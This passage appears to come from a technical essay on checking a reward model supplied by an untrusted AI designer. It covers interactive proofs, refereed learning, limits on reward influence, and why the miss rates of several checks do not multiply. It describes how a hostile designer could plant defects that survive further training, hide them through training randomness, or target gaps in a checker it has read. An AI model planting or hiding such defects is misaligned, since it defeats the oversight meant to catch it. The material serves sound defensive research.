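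PAC verification compares a rule's average error on a stated source with that of the best rule in an agreed class. It doesn't cover rare inputs or the answers a policy produces later in training, and the best rule in the class may still be a bad one. The team with the reward model also has limited need of it, because the team's own audit can determine whether the model meets the fixed 85% pass mark. Knowing how close 87% is to the best achievable figure would mainly help the team decide whether to ask for another attempt.

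A guarantee for each input would be stronger. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study a powerful, untrusted AI system that must convince a weaker, trusted one of a claim, such as that a piece of code meets its specification. They distinguish between training the trusted system to be right on average and training it so that no piece of code is likely to fool it. Only the second goal would cover rare defects, and a test on sampled code cannot show that a system has reached it.

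A checker can use two competing AI systems to compare components even when both components have very low error rates. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), the checker must choose the better of two models, and at least one of the two systems must be honest. The checker needs a random sample of the inputs on which the models differ, and these inputs may be extremely rare.

The checker first asks one system how many such inputs there are in total and in each half of the input space. If the other system disputes the count, it says which half is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half until a single input remains, which the checker can examine itself. For 100-bit inputs this takes 100 rounds, although there are about 10^30 possible inputs. The checker needs the true answer for only one input, to settle a dispute about what the right answer is.

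When all inputs are equally likely, the chosen model's error rate exceeds the better model's by at most a small fraction of the better model's rate. With a single untrusted system, the checker would need the true answers for almost all inputs to get the same guarantee. But the competing systems may need an impossibly long computation to do their part. The method also fails if both systems make the same mistake, because they then agree and the checker never looks at the wrong answer.

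### Needing less from the tests

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. They cite guidelines for British nuclear plants that forbid engineers to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The plants therefore need separate safety mechanisms. A team can restrict a component for the same reason.

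One restriction is to make the critical parts simple enough to read or prove correct. The team can move its most important rules into a short program around the network. One such rule denies a positive score to answers that cite titles missing from the library catalogue. The team should write this program itself, because a hostile designer could write code that only looks simple. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no application for which a proof gave practically complete assurance. Claude's recent proofs about 123 software libraries have changed that, but only for narrow properties such as memory safety.

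The team can also ask the designer for the training data, code and settings instead of a finished reward model. People then inspect these and train the model themselves, which prevents the designer from planting a defect directly in the weights. People should also choose the random numbers that training uses, because in the version of the theorem where testers have all the weights, the trainer hides the defect by manipulating only those numbers.

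In their paper on planted defects, Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verified training works best when the outside party supplies only computing power, and is much harder to use when that party supplies the expertise. An AI designer supplies the expertise, so its recipe may be the source of the problem. If the training data carry a hidden trait, people who follow the recipe will reproduce the trait.

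Other remedies keep the delivered weights in use. The team could train them further on its own data, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some planted defects survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disable a defect that depends on tiny changes, if the team knows how large those changes can be. Similarly, for text, the team could paraphrase every answer before the reward model scores it. This would usually remove an odd phrase, but it would also hide real differences in style.

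Limiting the effect of each score protects the team even if the defect remains. Suppose the drift penalty has strength β = 0.2, ordinary answers score about 0, and answers with the odd phrase score 10. The earlier formula, e^(r/β), then multiplies the odds of the phrase appearing by e^50, so the ideal policy would use it in almost every answer, even if the starting policy wrote it once in a million.

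Now suppose the team lets the new model move the baseline's score by at most c = 0.5 in either direction. Compared with the ideal policy for the baseline alone, the odds of any kind of answer can then rise by a factor of at most

e^(2c/β) = e^5, or about 150

If the policy trained on the baseline would write the phrase once in a million answers, the new one would write it at most 150 times in a million. The limit also slows good changes, because an excellent kind of answer that the baseline doesn't recognise can increase by no more than the same factor. The limit holds only for a single run from a fixed starting model. If the team does three runs in a row and measures drift from the latest model each time, the phrase could end up in about three quarters of all answers.

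### Why miss rates do not multiply

Several checks together catch more defects than one, but the gain is easy to overstate. Suppose the team has found that an audit, a red-team search and a comparison with the baseline each miss 10% of defects. If the misses were independent, only 0.1% of defects would escape all three.

Some defects are harder to find than others, whatever the method. Suppose one defect in ten is hard, and each of three checks misses 91% of the hard defects and 1% of the easy ones. Each check misses 10% of defects overall, but 7.5% escape all three, which is 75 times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three miss rates. Littlewood and Strigini use this variation in difficulty to explain why separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

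Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on each result, with each version failing once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the whole system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as one in 100.

A hostile designer is a greater risk because it chooses the defect. If it plants only hard defects, about 75% will escape all three checks in this example. If it knows how the checks work, it may find a defect that escapes them every time. The miss rate the team measured on accidental defects would then not help predict whether the checks will catch planted ones.

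Without evidence about how the misses overlap, the team can say only that the three checks together miss at most 10% of defects, the miss rate of the best single check. To support a lower figure, it has to plant defects in components, run all three checks on each component, and count the defects that every check misses. If it plants 60 random defects of one kind and the checks catch them all, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of defects of that kind would escape.

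Multiplying is justified in one special arrangement, which *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes. It pairs a complex part with one so simple that it may contain no errors at all. Suppose the reward model gives a positive score to an answer with a missing title once in 10,000 answers. People also judge that there is a 1% chance that the catalogue program contains any error. The chance that such a score gets through on a given answer is then at most

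1/10,000 × 1/100 = one in a million

Whether the program contains an error does not depend on how difficult the answer is. The two figures can therefore be multiplied, as long as the reward model is equally likely to fail whether or not the program has an error. A hostile designer that has read the program could break this condition by finding a gap in it and making the reward model fail there, so the team should keep the program's code from the designer.
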